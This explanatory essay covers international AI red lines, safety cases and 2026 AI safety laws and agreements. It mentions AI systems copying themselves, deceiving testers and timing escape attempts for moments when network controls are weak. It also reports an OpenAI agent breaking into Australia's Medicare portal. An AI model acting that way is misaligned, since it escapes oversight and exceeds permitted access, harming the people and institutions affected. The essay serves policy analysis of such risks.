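| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | A capability |
| Power seeking | Take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence | An action |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An effect or an action |
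| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A capability |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines | A capability |

A regulator would enforce these rules in different ways. It can test for a banned capability before release, and a system that has the capability breaks the rule even if it never uses it. This catches danger early, but it would also forbid a model that a security firm uses only to attack its own network. A system breaks the power-seeking rule only by acting, so a regulator would have to provoke the behaviour in a simulation or wait for it to happen. FAR.AI's overview blurs this difference by describing the list as a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power.

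Capability is also hard to define. Copying a model means copying files, so whether a system is "able" to copy itself depends heavily on whether somebody has given it access to those files and a computer to put them on. The same model could therefore comply with the rule in one data centre and break it in another. It is also unclear how to classify a model that has the skills to carry out a cyberattack but usually refuses, since a user may find a way around the refusal.

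The terms "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" are undefined. An AI agent that a company uses to win customers will increase its own influence if it does the job well, and a court would need some test for when it had gone too far. The reference to the weapons conventions is also odd, because those treaties bind states. An AI system cannot violate one in the ordinary legal sense, though it could help a state to do so.

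These faults would be serious in a statute. They are easier to excuse in a first draft from a two-day meeting, and the signatories asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. That work should probably start with the deception line, because if a model can fool its testers, they can't trust its results on the other four.

### A model above the early-warning threshold

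The Venice signatories tried to turn the red lines into a procedure by adding early-warning thresholds. These are levels of capability that show a model may be close to crossing a red line, so that regulators can act before it does.

The international body would make sure states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires. The company would first register its model. Tripwires are signs of danger, set in advance, that trigger a response.

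States "should mandate" regular testing for dangerous capabilities, as well as pre-release audits by outsiders with enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to check its claims. For example, if auditors find that a model can complete nine of the ten steps needed to copy itself to an outside server and run there, it has not crossed the red line on replication, but it has passed the early-warning threshold. If it could complete only two steps, limited testing would be enough.

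The company should then submit a safety case. It might estimate that the model tries to copy itself in one task out of 1,000, and that the network controls miss one attempt in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one escape in ten million tasks. That figure is correct only if the controls are no more likely to fail when the model makes an attempt than at other times, and a model that could recognise when the controls were weak would make its attempt then. The company should also explain how its incentives and lines of accountability favour safety.

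The wording is weaker for the next step, in which states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it. A country could therefore do everything the signatories thought it should and still have no power to block a release because of a bad safety case. Elsewhere the signatories wrote that developers "must demonstrate" to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, but they did not say what the authorities should do when a demonstration fails.

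After release, states "will need to" make sure somebody monitors the model. Monitoring "could include" continuous automated checks, a central database of incidents, and reports on the model's use in critical systems. Automated checks should also confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For example, if the company had assumed the model would have no internet access and a customer connected it, the system should shut down safely.

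Whether approval is compulsory matters a great deal. Without that requirement, a state would mostly be collecting documents. The Venice signatories also admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. If that is right, no company could honestly write a high-confidence safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, so a state that required approval would be imposing a moratorium on such models until the science improved, much as the biologists in 1975 deferred experiments for which no laboratory was secure enough.

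### Agreements without the word "treaty"

The Beijing signatories wanted "multilateral institutions and agreements" with enforcement mechanisms. The Venice signatories wrote about emergency preparedness agreements, an international body and a governance regime. Neither of these statements, nor the Ditchley one, uses the word "treaty" for what it asks for. A later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, likewise asks for an "international agreement".

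In international law, an agreement between states can be binding whatever they call it, so the missing word matters less than it might seem. The calls for enforcement mechanisms and penalties such as losing market access suggest that the scientists had binding rules in mind. But governments could also satisfy much of the Venice text with a joint declaration that carries no penalty. The looser wording may have helped people with ties to several governments to sign the same statement.

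The demands for domestic regulation are much clearer. "Mandatory registration" and audits that governments "should require" are binding law in any country that adopts them, and a country can adopt them without waiting for an international agreement.

### Whether rivals can check each other

The obvious objection to an international agreement is that neither China nor the United States could tell whether the other was complying. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever model is being trained inside, and a finished model is a set of files that a state can copy and hide. States have secretly broken agreements before, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

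The Venice signatories replied that states have made agreements before by relying on verification methods that both sides trusted, and could do so again. They wanted research into ways to check a developer's test results, and whether its safeguards are in place, without exposing its secrets. They listed independent audits, software that records a developer's actions, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for example, record how much computing a training run used without revealing the model.

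This is a reasonable research programme, but it does not yet answer the objection. The signatories wrote only that such methods "may" in future let states verify one another's claims. Their enforcement plan depends on this, because an international audit cannot fairly close markets to a country whose compliance it cannot check. The Safe AI Forum has kept working on the problem. Its staff helped to write Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for prospective research fellows, lists verification and joint Chinese and Western testing among the forum's projects.

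In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong wants independent checks that protect trade secrets and make deception harder. But Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to take all the politics out of technology. Even if verification worked perfectly, Beijing and Washington would still have to agree on where to set a red line and whose test data to use.

Some of the Venice proposals need less trust. A state can register and audit its own companies whatever its rival does, although this may slow them down. Emergency warnings also need less trust because they can be useful without either side inspecting the other's data centres, though neither can be sure that the other will report everything. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026, amid fierce competition and accusations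 of AI theft, the US and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

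## What governments and companies did after the calls

By December 2026, the European Union, China and three US states had passed binding laws for developers of advanced AI. The scientists had got much of what they wanted on incident reporting but very little on outside approval. No country had set up the international body they had asked for in Venice.

| Demand | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's filing rules |
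|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, of models | No | Yes, of companies | Yes, of public services |
| Outside audit | Only if the Commission orders an evaluation | No | No | Regulators test some models |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | In practice, mainly for content |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Under general cybersecurity rules |
| Power to shut a model down | Withdrawal from the EU market | No | No | Suspension of a service |
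| International body | No | No | No | No |

### How the laws work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have outside experts evaluate a model, but the developer doesn't have to wait for their findings before releasing it.

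California's legislature came closer to the scientists' demands in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That argument better supports extending the law to smaller models than vetoing it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

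SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out the audit, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unsafe releases.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same computing and revenue thresholds. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The amended version drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million. A law firm's article on JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*, describes audits of safety protocols as a condition of deployment, but the amended act only requires companies to explain how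 they use outside assessors.

New York's registration requirement is also weaker than the one the scientists wanted. A large developer must file its name, offices, main owners and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state. It does not have to list its models or training runs, so officials learn little from the filing about what the company is building.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened the registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law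 that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California and New York can both fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's voluntary commitments legally binding, but the company still decides what to commit to, so it can make compliance easy by promising little.

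China's rules of August 2023 depend on a model's audience, not on computing power. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service and file with the internet regulator. Officials often test the model and can hold up its launch, so this is the only one of the four systems that works like a licence. But officials mostly check for illegal or politically sensitive output, and models that a company uses only internally are exempt. A model that could copy itself to another server might well pass if it gave acceptable answers about politics. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments from July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group called China's requirements for the underlying models "modest". Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expected more testing before release.

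### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. States that join must apply it to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. For all other companies, under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), states need only "address" the risks, and may do so through measures they choose. States must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one. The treaty does not cover national defence.

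The treaty is not yet in force. The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. Ratification probably changed little for companies in Europe, because the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to them through the AI Act.

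### Voluntary commitments

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not commit them to any specific rules.

Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. Zhipu AI joined, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. As written, the Seoul promise is stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither law sets a risk level at which a company must stop developing or deploying a model. But companies chose their own thresholds and could change them without penalty. In the RAISE Act's findings, the New York State Legislature cited uneven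 disclosure under these voluntary frameworks as a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

In September 2026, the US government still preferred voluntary commitments to binding law. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

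Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the terms include an outside auditor, which is more than California or New York requires. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and no public authority can punish a company that ignores the findings. Trump proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement but did not say what it could do about a breach.

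Voluntary testing can also depend on diplomacy. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

### An agreement by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The campaign gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

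The experts who called for global AI red lines asked for a "political" agreement, which would not normally be binding law. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested a binding treaty as the last step, after states had drafted the lines and scientists had published standards for checking them.

With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The closest is a statement issued on 22 September 2026 by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release, outside assessment and shared incident reports. They also wanted UN members to "consider" a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but neither the United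 States nor China, where companies build most frontier models. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries another year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The day after the 21 countries' statement, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* proposed licensing frontier AI in the same way as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as safe to deploy. This went further than the Venice signatories, who had written only that states "could" require expert approval.

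Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more, and could do so without waiting for a regulator. But they set prices from past losses, and a new kind of accident has few. They also could not cover the losses from a large enough catastrophe, so insurance could supplement a licence but not replace it.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of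 incidents.

The October letter is closer to the biologists' approach in 1975 than the pause letter was, because it has a narrow subject and a practical remedy. Its signatories asked laboratories to adopt strict containment at once while governments worked on formal rules. David Lie, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Riehl that the drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Canada's AI minister had recently suggested a "technology stability board" with similar functions, but the proposal has not been adopted.

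### The Medicare breach and the Beijing red line

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

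The Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids AI systems that are able to cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm autonomously. The breach did not cause such harm, but a system that gets into a government health portal without permission might be able to do much worse there. A regulator would need to know how much help the agent had, how well the portal was protected and whether the agent could have altered or stolen records in bulk. On the public facts, the breach is better evidence that the system had passed an early-warning threshold than that it had crossed the red line. Under the Venice proposals, passing that threshold would have been enough to require a safety case.

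The three-month silence is a clearer failure, and New York's 72-hour rule would probably not have prevented it even if it had been in force. The RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in with minor effects would usually not qualify, and any report would go to an office in New York, not to Canberra. The October letter's signatories wanted developers to report every security incident in which containment failed, whatever the damage, which would cover such near misses.

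### Objections to further law

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives regulators more power than either American law, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several of the 2026 incidents began in companies' own test environments. The Commission narrows this gap by expecting developers to assess systemic risks from the start of a large training run. Still, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the September statement asking for mandatory testing and a possible international body, which is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's claim.

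Yann LeCun did not sign the October letter and has argued that the incidents are mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. His argument fairly answers anyone who treats a break-in as proof that AI will kill everyone, but it is a weaker objection to the letter, which calls for better engineering. Governments regulate aircraft design partly because crashes, too, are often engineering failures.

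In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for example because large firms can afford paperwork that their smaller rivals can't.

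Regulatory capture is a real danger in a licensing system, where a long wait for approval could put a start-up out of business. The danger is smaller under the California and New York laws, because most of their duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A company's support for a rule also doesn't explain why university scientists with no AI products to sell have asked for similar rules since 2023. Capture can happen even without legislation. Under the White House accord, the companies run the controls and their own boards judge the results, which gives them more influence over their supervision than most statutes would.

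### What the statements can take credit for

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners of IDAIS, has made the largest claim for its influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang described the dialogues' results and statements as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. But the claim appeared in the organisers' own announcement, and Zhang did not name a law or policy that drew on the dialogues.

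It is easier to show that the scientists had access to officials. Officials signed some of the statements, and participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Andrew Yao, another convener, and Xue Lan, who took part in Venice, among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. Such positions gave the scientists a way to influence policy, though they may also have been invited to the dialogues because they were already influential.

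The timing suggests that IDAIS was not the source of China's basic position. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI. On 20 October 2023, eleven days before the Ditchley statement was released, China supported discussing an international institution to govern AI.

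Xi Jinping's later wording is more suggestive. In July 2026 he called for "early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, which sounds like the Venice statement, but governments use the same phrases about floods and epidemics. Lu writes in DigiChina that safety matters more to Beijing now because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and China wants to lead internationally. Lu also thinks China's leaders want to show people like the Red Lines signatories that they share their concerns. If so, the scientists had some influence as an audience, even if nobody copied their wording.

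The American laws, too, may share an earlier source with the Beijing list. The RAISE Act covers weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and deception, which are all on that list. But President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued more than four months before the Beijing meeting, had already named all three as dangers of powerful models and used the 10²⁶ threshold.

The influence of the 2023 statements is easier to trace. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September. The Center for AI Safety had published that statement, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio publicly supported. After the veto, state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53, and New York's amended act copies many of SB 53's definitions. The people behind the extinction statement therefore helped start the process that led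 to two state laws, although the audit and shutdown requirements were dropped.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) offers the rival explanation that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The September statement by 21 countries fits this quite well. Scientists had been asking for mandatory testing and an international body for two years or more, and the countries' leaders endorsed the idea only after a summer of break-ins by AI systems. The leaders cited both the incidents and the warnings from scientists and executives. The incidents probably explain the timing, but scientists had already worked out much of what the leaders asked for.
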